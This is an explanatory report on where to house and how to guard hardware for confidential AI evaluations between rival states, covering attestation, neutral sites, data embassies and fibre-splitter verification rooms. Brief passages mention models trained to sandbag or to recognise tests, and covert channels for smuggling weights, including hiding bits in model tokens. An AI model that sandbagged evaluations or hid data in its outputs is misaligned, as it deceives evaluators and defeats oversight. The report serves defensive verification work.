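# Where to Keep AI Evaluation Hardware, and Who Guards It, When Rival States Test Each Other's Models

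## What a confidential evaluation between rival states needs

Companies and governments test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The tester gives the model questions and tasks and scores its answers. Normally, either the developer gives the tester access to the model or the tester gives the developer the questions. A confidential evaluation is meant to avoid both. The model answers the questions inside a computer that neither side can look into, and only an agreed result comes out.

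A confidential evaluation between rival states is difficult because the computer has to be in somebody's building, and people with physical access to it can attack it in ways that a remote hacker cannot. Proposals therefore differ on where to put the hardware and who should guard it. Some favour neutral ground under joint control, others a guarded room in the tested country, and others sealed racks with no resident guards.

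### States A and B

Suppose state A has built a powerful model, and state B wants to know whether it could help someone design a new pathogen. B's scientists have written 400 questions to test this. B will not share them with A, because A could train the model to fail them and because the questions hint at what B knows about making pathogens. A will not hand over the model. The technical literature calls A, the tested state, the prover, and B, the checking state, the verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put each state in both roles. B's model may be tested next month, so each state has a reason to ask for rules it could accept in either role.

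The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a very similar evaluation, in which the developer and evaluator agree on a program that both can review. They run it on the developer's private model and the evaluator's private test set, and learn only the final result. The board thinks recent chips can already support some evaluations of this kind, but doubts that the secrecy would hold against everything a state could do to break it.

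A's main fear is that B will copy the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Some large models have a trillion or more. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, or retrain it for other purposes, without paying to develop it. If the machine is in B, engineers there can open the case, attach probes to the wiring between processor and memory, record the power draw, and try again later with better equipment.

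B fears that its questions will leak. A file of 400 questions takes up less than a megabyte, while a trillion weights take up roughly a terabyte, so a leak far too slow to extract the model could extract the test in an afternoon. If the machine is in A, A's engineers have the probes and the time to attack it, and a single success ruins the test permanently.

Either state might also want to forge the result. A would like a low score, while B might like a high one as grounds for demanding restrictions. If A holds the machine, B can't be sure that the score came from the agreed program rather than one that prints a harmless number whatever the model does. If B holds it, A has the same doubt and no comfortable way to settle it, because the obvious way to challenge a false score is to repeat the test where others can see the confidential model.

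Harack and colleagues treat this conflict as the central political problem for some AI agreements. They call it the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that being open enough to show compliance would make it less safe.

Even if the hardware is well guarded, A could bring a weaker model than the one it really uses, or one trained to underperform in tests (sandbagging). A can make substitution harder by handing over a hash of the weights in advance. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes, so it ties the tested copy to the declared one without revealing either. Other kinds of inspection are needed to check whether A's laboratories and ministries actually run the declared model.

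### What the chip can promise

The usual technical starting point is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a common design in which the processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips. The key stays in registers that no software can read. The owner's software still moves the data around, but only in encrypted form. However, it can see which parts of memory the program uses.

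A large model runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and is too big for a single TEE. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode and can encrypt its traffic with the main processor, but Gloria Z judges TEE support less mature on GPUs than on ordinary processors.

Neither state can look inside while the program runs, so both depend on attestation, a signed statement by a chip of what it is and what software it runs. In the case of A and B it would work roughly like this:

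1. A and B review the evaluation program and record its hash.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a hash of each layer of software and adds it to a record that shows any later tampering.
3. The chip signs a report of that record and sends it to both states.
4. If the report matches the program they reviewed, A sends its encrypted weights and B its encrypted questions.
5. The program runs the test and releases the score.

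A signature's reliability depends on the key that made it. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip, which is used to certify the keys that sign attestations. The manufacturer's certificate is at the top of this chain. Someone who extracts the secret key from a chip could sign a report saying that the agreed program is running in a TEE when it is running unprotected, and both states would send their secrets to it. A manufacturer under pressure from its government might enable the same deception by certifying a false key.

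Attestation also shows only which program is running, not whether that program keeps data confidential. Gloria Z notes that software that sends its data to another server destroys confidentiality even if the encryption is never broken. A and B therefore have to read the code. They also have to keep the output small, because a long, detailed result could contain hidden pieces of the weights or the questions.

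The trusted computing base is every part that must work correctly for the security to hold. Here it includes at least the processor, its built-in software, the hardware key and the evaluation program. Specialists try to keep this base small because a small base is easier to check thoroughly. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the two sides cannot trust the same chip. Under his rules, a state distrusts every processor it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspection. He doubts that rival governments will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign states, "let alone their own governments".

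The holder of a machine can also bypass the encryption through side channels or fault injection. A side channel is an unintended path, such as radio emission or power draw, by which a computer reveals information. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock, temperature or surroundings to cause an error that helps an attacker, such as skipping a password check. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, keeps out remote intruders and stops a malicious program from sending the weights away, but it does not protect against someone who can physically open the machine.

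Guards and sensors can deal with the technician, but they create a problem familiar to nuclear inspectors. Suppose B installs a radio sensor beside the rack to check that nobody is using a hidden transmitter. A needs certification, the assurance that the sensor itself leaks no secrets, while B needs authentication, the assurance that the sensor's readings are genuine. These needs conflict because A would like to take the sensor apart before letting it near the model, but B cannot easily trust a sensor that A has taken apart.

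### The covert adversary

No one can promise perfect security against a state's best engineers. Cankaya argues that a verification system between treaty partners does not need it, and draws on *Security Against Covert Adversaries* by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is an opponent who cheats only where the risk of being caught is low. A state that has joined an agreement usually fits the description, because it wants to go on enjoying the agreement while it cheats. The threat of exposure deters such a state when

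*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain.

Repeated checks favour the defender. If each act of cheating has the same independent chance *p* of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of *n* acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At only 5% per act, a state that cheats 50 times has about a 92% chance of being caught at least once. For this reason, Cankaya accepts random samples.

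This arithmetic works better for some offences than for others. A secret training run has to continue for weeks, and each day is another chance to find it. B needs to steal A's weights only once, and later checks cannot undo the theft, so the inequality has to hold for that single attempt, with *G* set at the value of a leading AI model. A slow leak falls between the two, because the thief has to keep it going until enough data has come out.

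Rehearsal weakens the defence further. Cankaya concedes that a state can build a replica of the whole arrangement, practise in secret, and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. If practice cuts the risk of exposure per act from 5% to 0.1%, the chance of exposure over 50 acts drops from 92% to about 5%. The true chance may be lower still, because the acts are no longer independent, and a trick that beats the sensors once will probably beat them again. Cankaya replies that every attempt must get through all the layers of defence at once. This is persuasive for whatever a replica cannot reproduce, such as inspections at random times or a guard who happens to turn round, but much less so for a flaw in a chip that anyone can buy.

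A check can fail because of a deliberate attack, a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, or a bug in the evaluation software. If A can blame its cheating on a malfunction, it has less to fear from being caught, but if B treats every malfunction as a breach, false alarms will wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to run the system first to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends in a finding of error or malice. He has not yet specified these steps and asks his readers what they should be.

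### Where, and under whose guard

The host state is where the hardware is located, and may be A, B or a third country. The site operator runs the building's power, cooling, network and repairs, and may be a different party from the guards. Under joint custody, nobody can reach, move or alter the hardware unless both A and B are present or consent. The table lists the concerns that one or both of them would still have under each combination.

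| Where the hardware stands | One state guards it | Both states guard it | A third party guards it | Seals and sensors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested state (A) | If A guards, B's questions and the result are at risk | A must admit B's guards, and still controls the surroundings | B relies on outsiders working on A's soil | A is alone with the machine between inspections |
| Checking state (B) | If B guards, A's weights and the result are at risk | A's weights leave home, and B controls the surroundings | A relies on outsiders working on B's soil | B is alone with the machine between inspections |
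| Third country | The absent state carries the risk | Both must watch the host as well as each other | Both must trust the guards and the host | The host or an intruder may reach the machine unseen |

Few people defend the options in this table that leave one rival alone with the machine. The serious dispute is over how much guarding is enough. Cankaya considers seals and cameras a useful layer but expects that, for the foreseeable future, somebody or something will have to physically watch the hardware whenever it is in use. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, and the UN board mentions neutral centres that the parties build and secure together.

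### The position in late 2026

No known coverage of the autumn's talks between the United States and China reports a site where rival states test each other's models, or negotiations to build one. The two governments may have discussed one privately, and other pairs of states could be talking too. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to the statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue was due to meet again in November.

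Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had recommended something similar in July, naming tests for the ability to discover new pathogens or to escape human control. Two states can compare methods without a shared machine, because each can keep testing only its own models.

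At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions no joint test site and does not say whether the November session of the dialogue took place. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that a week later neither government had explained how the pledge would work. In the days before the summit, Washington had also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, which is an awkward background for agreeing on shared evaluation hardware.

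The engineering is still at the testbed stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that would check a declared computation by rerunning it. It also describes a separate testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Neither tests a company's private model on a government institute's private questions. Such a trial within one country would test the software and the attestation steps well, but it would provide little evidence about custody, because a company and an institute under the same courts have much less to fear from each other than A and B do.

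Estimates of how long the rest will take vary widely. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN board found that some experts thought verification hardware fit for use between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, says that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements both countries could accept still need research, testing and work with the authorities.

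## The case for a neutral site under joint control

A hash handed over in advance lets B confirm that the tested model is the declared one, but B still does not know whether A's laboratories use that model. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that would address both points, at least for the machines A declares. A trains and runs its models in its own data centre, and a second data centre on neutral ground checks what happened in the first.

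### From A's data centre to a shared result

The link between the buildings is a stream of cryptographic commitments. To commit to a file *m*, the hardware picks a random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

where *H* is a hash function. B cannot work back from *c* to the file, and A cannot later produce a different file that fits *c*. If A brings *r* and *m* to the neutral site, a computer there can repeat the calculation and confirm that this is the file A's data centre handled weeks earlier. For A and B, the whole process would go roughly like this:

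1. A and B inspect A's data centre, agree on which machines it contains, and install sensors that would reveal tampering. They also set up a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross without B noticing.
2. As A trains or runs a model, the hardware sends B commitments to the code, the data and the model.
3. A encrypts the model and its records and sends them to the neutral site. B encrypts its questions and sends them too.
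4. A protected computer at the site decrypts both and checks A's files against the commitments.
5. The agreed program runs the test, and both states receive the same result.
6. The site deletes the model, the records and the questions, and both states verify the deletion.

A's hardware can produce the commitments in two ways. Chips with a confidential mode can attest to the code and data they handle. Network equipment can also log the traffic between groups of machines and send B a commitment to each piece, which works even if A's chips have no confidential mode. If both methods were used, a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems. The network method was still speculative when Harack and colleagues published it in July 2025. A later proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), puts the check at the uplink that connects a data centre's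 clusters to the outside world, so nobody has to fit a device to every chip.

In a stricter variant, a new model leaves A's training machines locked with two keys, one from each state. A cannot use the model until the neutral site has tested it and B has released its key. Because the model may have cost a great deal to train, A has a strong reason to clear up any doubts quickly. But B also gains leverage, since A may never get the model back if the two states fall out during a test. A would therefore probably insist on a deadline for B to release its key or state its objection.

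The main strength of the scheme is that A's weights and B's questions meet only in a place built for the purpose, so neither state's secrets enter the other's territory. The test also runs on the actual model instead of relying on indirect evidence such as electricity use. The site can be small, because a trillion weights fit in the memory of one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and guards can watch one rack far more closely than a hall full of them. They would need to, because Nvidia does not intend the confidential mode of its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, as Harack and colleagues note, so the building has to provide that protection.

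The scheme cannot by itself cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send data out or bring data in. This hardly matters for a list of biology questions but is awkward for a hacking test, in which the model may work for hours with many tools. For that test, B would have to build a mock network inside the site for the model to attack.

### Who runs the building, and whose land it stands on

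In this proposal, a site is neutral if a third state or an international institution controls it and the host state is not closely aligned with either rival. Harack and colleagues want both conditions met for sensitive tests.

If an international agency ran the site in B's capital, B's government would decide which technicians got visas and which equipment cleared customs, even if the agency's staff were fair. It could also rent the building next door and listen for radio signals. If the site were in a neutral country but run by a contractor from B, people who answer to B could move freely through the building, even though the host might have no interest in A's model.

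States A and B share custody of the site, so in normal operation "nothing gets in or out without them both agreeing". This could mean two locks on the door, two inspections of every spare part and two signatures before a technician opens a rack. Each state might also keep the right to wipe the machines without the other's consent if it feared an attack.

Such a rule lets each state block repairs as well as theft. If A expects a bad score, it can delay a replacement chip for weeks by finding fault with the paperwork. The agreement would need a time limit for objections and another site for testing if one state blocks the first. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral sites in different countries. The states could then repeat a disputed test elsewhere, and no host could extract concessions by threatening to close the only site.

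Extra sites are a risk for A, though, because each one that tests the model receives a copy of the weights. If three sites each have a 2% chance of losing the model, the chance that at least one loses it is almost 6%. It would be safer to keep the other sites in reserve and send the model there only when one state disputes a result.

Both states would want to watch the building go up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Harack et al., 2025) suggests borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities against their declared designs. Similar checks could rule out hidden rooms with undeclared computers, and cameras could show whether anyone had tampered with the chips or the monitoring equipment. Converting an existing building might be possible, but the paper warns that checking all of it could use up some of the money saved.

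### Human assessors

Automated tests will sometimes give unclear results. If A's model refuses 30 of B's 400 questions, B may suspect that A trained it to recognise tests, while A may call the refusals ordinary caution. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could then examine the evidence inside the neutral site. A would have to approve whatever the assessors see, through a vote on the site's protected computers. Each assessor could send out one bit per judgement, a yes or no on whether the material complies with the agreement.

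Microsoft and Huawei already do something similar when they let governments examine their source code in controlled rooms under tight physical restrictions. Assessors at the neutral site would face a much stricter limit on what they could report.

A terabyte of weights is about 8 trillion bits, which would take some 15 million years to send out through one-bit judgements made once a minute. However, a single bit can answer a valuable question. If the agreement let an assessor report whether A had used a particular training method, B could learn what its spies had sought for years. A therefore has to approve the wording of each question as well as the length of the answer. Timing can carry information too, since a judgement that arrives at 10:07 instead of 10:08 might be a prearranged signal. The site could deal with this by releasing answers at fixed times. Harack and colleagues do not specify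 how to send the bit, but they mention flags that both states could watch from far outside the building.

Assessors pose a harder problem than computers because the site cannot wipe their memories. A moderate precaution would be to ban them from working for any state or leading AI company for some years. An extreme one would be to have them live and work for years in isolated places that A has checked. Recruiting people for this would be hard, and Harack and colleagues think the arrangement unworkable in most cases, but they would keep it in reserve for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement. They also doubt that people could add much to what their tools find in a huge file of weights, and expect human judgement to be more useful on small items, such as a plan for how A will use the model.

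### Moving larger workloads to the site

A neutral data centre could also be used to train models or run them for everyday use. The model would then never have to leave the building for a test. Harack and colleagues expect B to trust such a site more than any data centre that A runs itself. Concentrating more work there would also leave inspectors with fewer buildings to watch and give A more to lose by leaving the agreement.

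Chips kept at the neutral site work like a deposit that a state loses if it walks out. Suppose state A owns a million advanced chips and keeps 200,000 of them there. If it leaves, it loses a fifth of its computing power until it can buy replacements. State B makes a similar deposit, and the two raise their shares gradually and in step so that neither takes the risk alone. The deposits lose value as the chips age, so both states would have to keep renewing them. If A believes that its other 800,000 chips are enough for a decisive lead, it may still decide to give up its deposit and leave.

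Some of the reasons for trusting a small site also apply less to a large one. Harack and colleagues argue that a host gains little, if any, power from providing neutral computers. This is plausible for a rack of test machines that A and B could replace in months, but much less so for 200,000 chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a think-tank study of American facilities abroad, warns that host states may gain leverage they could use in a crisis, and that moving out would be expensive. The case is stronger for a small site that only runs tests. If it worked for several years, the two states would have some basis for deciding whether to move anything else there.

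### Watching a sealed site

A site holding such secrets would ideally have no connection to the outside. But B's government will want to know immediately if somebody opens a rack, which requires a signal from the site, and data could leak through the same channel. If the monitoring equipment has no outside connection either, both governments depend on their guards and on recorders that stay inside, and somebody has to check the recorders for tampering. Harack and colleagues raise this problem without solving it, but they note that a site with a cable to the outside could handle it more directly by designating what information may leave and controlling it tightly.

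A signal of one bit a minute, meaning that every sensor reads normal, might be enough. Over a week-long test this comes to 10,080 bits, or about 1.3 kilobytes. An attacker with complete control of the signal could send out only a tiny fraction of A's weights, but about eight of B's questions if each is 150 characters long. The real leak would be smaller, because every false alarm would bring the inspectors. These estimates assume that trusted hardware fixes when each bit leaves and that nothing else can get onto the cable.

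The rest of the security problem is much harder to solve. Harack and colleagues say the main technical barriers to building the site are security problems with no publicly known robust solutions. Mutual verification makes these problems harder, they say, because every channel B uses to check the site is also a possible route for an attack. They think construction could plausibly start immediately, but say it is not fully clear whether anyone can build such a facility or how long it would take. Several of their other proposals depend on the facility.

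*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level, which the scale's designers call "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. A neutral site would need most of these measures, but only in one building. There are too few inspectors to keep permanent teams in hundreds of data centres, but that shortage is a weak objection to staffing a single site day and night.

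### What makes a host acceptable

Even with joint guards inside, the host state controls everything outside the walls. It can seize the building by force, block guards or spare parts from entering, and monitor signals from the site. A and B would want a treaty that limits these powers. The nearest documented precedent is the data embassy, a data centre in one country that holds another country's data under protections similar to those of a diplomatic mission.

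Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 for a data embassy, which Euronews (2019) describes as nothing more than a room full of servers. Estonia wanted to keep the state running through a huge cyberattack or an invasion, and Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* names Russia as the only possible invader. The treaty text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament.

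Monaco followed in 2021. The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* explains that Monaco, which covers only 2 square kilometres, is too small to keep a distant copy of its data at home. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022) contains its agreement. The table compares the main terms of the two agreements with what a site for two rivals would probably need.

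| Issue | Luxembourg's terms | What A and B would need |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by the host's officials | Only with the guest state's consent | Consent from both A and B |
| Fire and other emergencies | The host may presume consent | A way to protect the secrets before anyone enters |
| Equipment and data | Exempt from seizure | The same, with rules for shared machines |
| Staff | No personal immunity | Immunity for guards and assessors |
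| Entry by the guest's people | The host may not obstruct Monaco's authorised people | The same for both states, and for their spare parts |
| New site operator | Monaco gets six months' notice, except in urgent cases | A veto for each state |
| Ending the agreement | Estonia or Luxembourg may end theirs with 24 months' notice | Enough time to remove or destroy the hardware |

Luxembourg's government says in both bills that these centres are not legally embassies. In its report on a Saudi draft law for data embassies, EnterpriseAM notes that the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects diplomatic missions, might not apply to a data centre. A and B would therefore have to write each protection into their own treaty. The Saudi draft gives guest countries 120 days to retrieve their data after an agreement ends. That would be ample for a small test site that deletes everything after each test,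 but tight for one with 200,000 chips.

The emergency clause would be dangerous between rivals. Estonia can accept a rule that lets Luxembourg's firefighters in because it does not expect Luxembourg to stage an emergency, but A might well expect B to pay somebody to set off the alarm. The lack of immunity for staff would also be a problem, since the host's police could arrest a guard and its courts could order an assessor to testify about what he had seen.

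Estonia and Luxembourg are also NATO allies, and Luxembourg's government promised that the building would meet NATO's standards for physical security. That is reassuring for Estonia, but China would have good reason to refuse the same arrangement for a test with the United States. Switzerland is offering to host digital embassies on the strength of its neutrality, stability and privacy law, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*. A Swiss state secretary compared the framework under discussion to a Vienna Convention for digital embassies. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) launched a global framework meant to reduce uncertainty about such hosting. A standard text could save A and B some work on immunity, but each would still have to find out whether the host's intelligence services cooperate with the other side, and neither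 could rely on the host's answer.

Who runs the site and who supplies its equipment matter as much as which country hosts it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and found that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign entities run the facility. A Swiss site run by an American or Chinese company would therefore be a poor choice for a test between the United States and China. Luxembourg avoids part of this problem in Monaco's case because a company majority-owned by the Luxembourg state owns the premises. But a host that runs its own building will probably still have to buy its chips from a company in one of the rival states or an ally.

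The host also has to protect the site from other attackers. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety. Distance from a likely war would matter more to A and B than the cheap energy and plentiful capital that attract data centres to the Gulf states, because a site with a few racks uses little electricity.

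## The case for a guarded room in the tested state's own data centre

A neutral site requires A to send its weights abroad and to rely on a host whose territory and police it does not control. In his working draft, Cankaya proposes bringing B's computers to A instead. The checks would take place in a sealed room inside A's data centre, and A's confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

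Cankaya assumes that rivals cannot trust the same chip, partly because sabotage can be so hard to detect. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a processor by altering the trace amounts of other elements that control how its silicon conducts. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout intact, so it would probably go unnoticed even under an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore advises against trying to build a processor that both states trust. Instead, each state brings its own, and the two share only parts simple enough for both to inspect, mostly glass fibre.

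The plan needs no host country and no new kind of chip. Cankaya aims for a system that the two states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the AI hardware it monitors. If this is realistic, they could begin long before agreeing on a neutral site.

### Three clusters in a sealed room

The room contains at least three small computer clusters. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. They come from different supply chains and run different software, so an attacker cannot use one flaw against all of them. The whole installation might fit in three racks.

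Cankaya designed the room to check how A uses its chips. Taps on the cables of A's data centre hash the traffic and send B the hashes, while A keeps the traffic itself. B can later pick hashes at random and demand a check:

1. B sends the chosen hashes into the room over a one-way link.
2. A sends in the matching data, the model and a record of how it ran the original computation.
3. Glass splitters give all three clusters the same inputs.
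4. Each cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed test.
5. The clusters compare their results.
6. If they agree, the result goes to both states at once.

If A cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, either A misdescribed its work or something broke, and the states have to investigate. If the clusters disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room.

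Requiring all three clusters to agree before a result is released protects A, because under a two-to-one vote B and a friendly third party could release data over A's objection. The rule also lets A block a bad score by making its own cluster disagree, though B would know at once that something was wrong. Even a blocked result can reveal one bit of information, so the states need to limit how many blocked results they will accept.

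During a check, B's cluster and the third party's cluster both hold A's weights in memory. A can accept this only if those machines cannot send the weights out except through a fibre that A watches. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter.

### Why fibre is easier to check than a chip

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light leaks from one core into the other. A signal enters on one fibre and leaves on both. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, points out that a splitter has no transistors and no firmware. An inspector can examine the glass under a microscope, whereas a modern processor has billions of transistors and its behaviour depends on its software. If either state doubts a splitter, it can swap in a spare and take the suspect one to a laboratory.

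Splitters let each state check what the other's machines send out. When B's cluster sends out a result, A receives a copy and compares it with the result from its own cluster. If B's result also contained a fragment of the weights, the two would not match.

B's machine might still hide a message in the exact timing of the pulses or in a slight change of wavelength. To prevent this, A puts a repeater on the line. The repeater turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again with A's own laser, at times B's machine doesn't choose. Because the repeater could alter the result, another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to B's machine, which compares the copy with what it sent.

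The link for B's requests must be a data diode, which carries data in only one direction. An optical isolator lets light pass only one way. For extra assurance, only the sending end has a laser, only the receiving end has a light sensor, and A uses splitters to check for light travelling backwards.

All this secures the known cables, but inspectors still have to establish that there are no others. A fibre is less than a millimetre thick, and someone could hide one inside almost any solid object, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), another report from Cankaya's institute, MIRI.

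### The tap on the outside line

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and four colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) applies the same idea to the taps. It describes a gateway between A's machines and the outside world. B's processor hashes the traffic, and a splitter gives A a copy of every hash on its way to B. A can repeat the calculation to confirm that B receives only the hashes.

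B has the opposite worry, that A will use ordinary traffic to smuggle out the results of a secret computation. Internet traffic contains numbers that the sender picks at random, such as the starting number of a connection, and A could choose them to encode a message. The gateway overwrites these numbers, but neither state may choose the replacements. Each state therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, writing a 1 wherever their bits differ. If A's number is 1011 and B's is 0110, the gateway uses 1101. Neither state can steer the result, because each committed before seeing the other's number. The gateway also holds traffic briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and releases it on a fixed schedule so that A can't encode a message in the timing.

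A much larger gap remains in the model's own answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that A could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of one) if B can recompute the answers only approximately. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. B would have to recompute the answers exactly to close this gap.

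The team has tested the gateway only in simulation, and expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months. Many of the parts can be bought. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange already uses taps built on programmable chips, and Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* is a lab notebook that works through the design of a hashing device. But rival states, unlike a stock exchange, have to assume that the maker of their taps works for the other side.

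### Making different computers agree exactly

Exact recomputation is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs add huge numbers of values in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling together. A rounding difference can change one word of a model's answer, which can then change all the words after it.

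In the sealed room, rounding could make three uncompromised clusters produce different outputs, which would block the result. If the states agreed to ignore small differences, an attacker could hide messages in them.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU with the same settings gave identical results, even on cards rented from different companies. The exception was software that let parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, which he says has become rare. To reproduce a result, B needs to know five things:

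- the type of GPU
- the exact weights
- how A divided the work between chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the machine processed together at each step

Only the number of requests changes while the model runs, and A can record it as a single integer.

He then wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of a GPU, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One type of block in the model gave identical values on all four Nvidia GPUs he tried. In a more complicated type, all 71 million intermediate values matched on a 4,000-token text. If this works for larger models, B could check a computation from A's Nvidia GPUs on processors made in B.

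Imitating a GPU is slow, but a short test leaves little to recheck. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 typical requests a day would occupy about three large server processors, for a model that uses 100 billion of its weights on each token. Reproducing the GPU's rounding raises his estimate to at least 30. B's 400 questions are an eighth of that load, so about four processors might recheck the answers in a day. A hacking test in which the model works for hours would need far more.

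The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. Cankaya expects that adding them will require no new kind of arithmetic. He has tested the program only on Nvidia hardware, and only on models answering prompts, not on training. The lack of evidence on training matters less for B's questions than for a treaty that limits training, since a test only requires the model to answer.

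### A small controller and a fast chip

Each state could also put commercial GPUs in its cluster without trusting them. A small controller, which the state builds itself, gives the GPU the inputs, withholds the answer that A claims, and then compares the GPU's result with it. A sabotaged GPU cannot fake a match with an answer it has never received. The controller's job is so simple that engineers may be able to prove its logic correct. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research system whose prototype checking device took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

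This works well when A has already run the computation elsewhere. When the model sees B's questions for the first time, there is no earlier answer to withhold, so the clusters can only compare their answers with one another. If all three used the same type of GPU, one act of sabotage could give them all the same false score. The states could reduce this risk by generating the answers on fast GPUs and rechecking a random sample on their own processors. The GPUs would still hold A's weights in memory, though, and the controller could do nothing about a hidden radio inside one.

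### The problem of B's questions

Cankaya's design protects A's secrets much better than B's. When B checks how A used its chips, the sensitive inputs belong to A, and B sends in only a list of hashes. In a confidential evaluation, B also sends in its 400 questions. If B sent them the same way, A's cluster would receive them, and A's splitter on the incoming line would copy them before they reached the room. Encryption would not help if A's cluster held the key, because A built that cluster and could have kept a copy.

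B could insist that A's splitter and recorder stay inside the sealed room, and that guards treat A's cluster as strictly as B's. Alternatively, only B's cluster and the third party's could receive the questions. A could not then recompute the score, but a score from 0 to 400 holds less than 9 bits, so it could carry very little of any stolen weights. A would have to trust the third party to catch a forged score. B could also write questions it was willing to lose after one use, which might be practical for routine tests but not for questions that hint at what B knows about pathogens.

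Radio leaks matter more in the guarded room than in the rest of the data centre. MIRI thinks hidden channels from ordinary servers can realistically be limited to a few kilobits a second, but even at one kilobit a second, 400 test questions of 150 characters each could leak in eight minutes.

### Many local rooms or one shared site

Even encrypted data is safer at home, because anyone who copies an encrypted file can keep it until they steal the key or find a weakness in the encryption, and A cannot get the copy back. This advantage shrinks as the model ages, since a five-year-old model is worth much less than a new one.

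The main drawback is the number of rooms, since Cankaya admits that each one is another place from which A's secrets could leak to B. He leaves open whether fewer rooms, with a secure way of sending data to them, would be better. The risks add up, as they do with extra neutral sites, so each of 20 rooms would have to be about 20 times as safe as a single shared site to keep the total risk the same. The rooms would probably also share a design, so if B found a flaw in one, it might be able to exploit it in all of them.

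This objection is much weaker if B only wants to test a model now and then. A could set up one room and send the model there over its own network. A would need many rooms only if B wanted to check everyday work in every data centre without any data moving between buildings.

| Issue | A room in each of A's data centres | One room in A | One neutral site |
|---|---|---|---|
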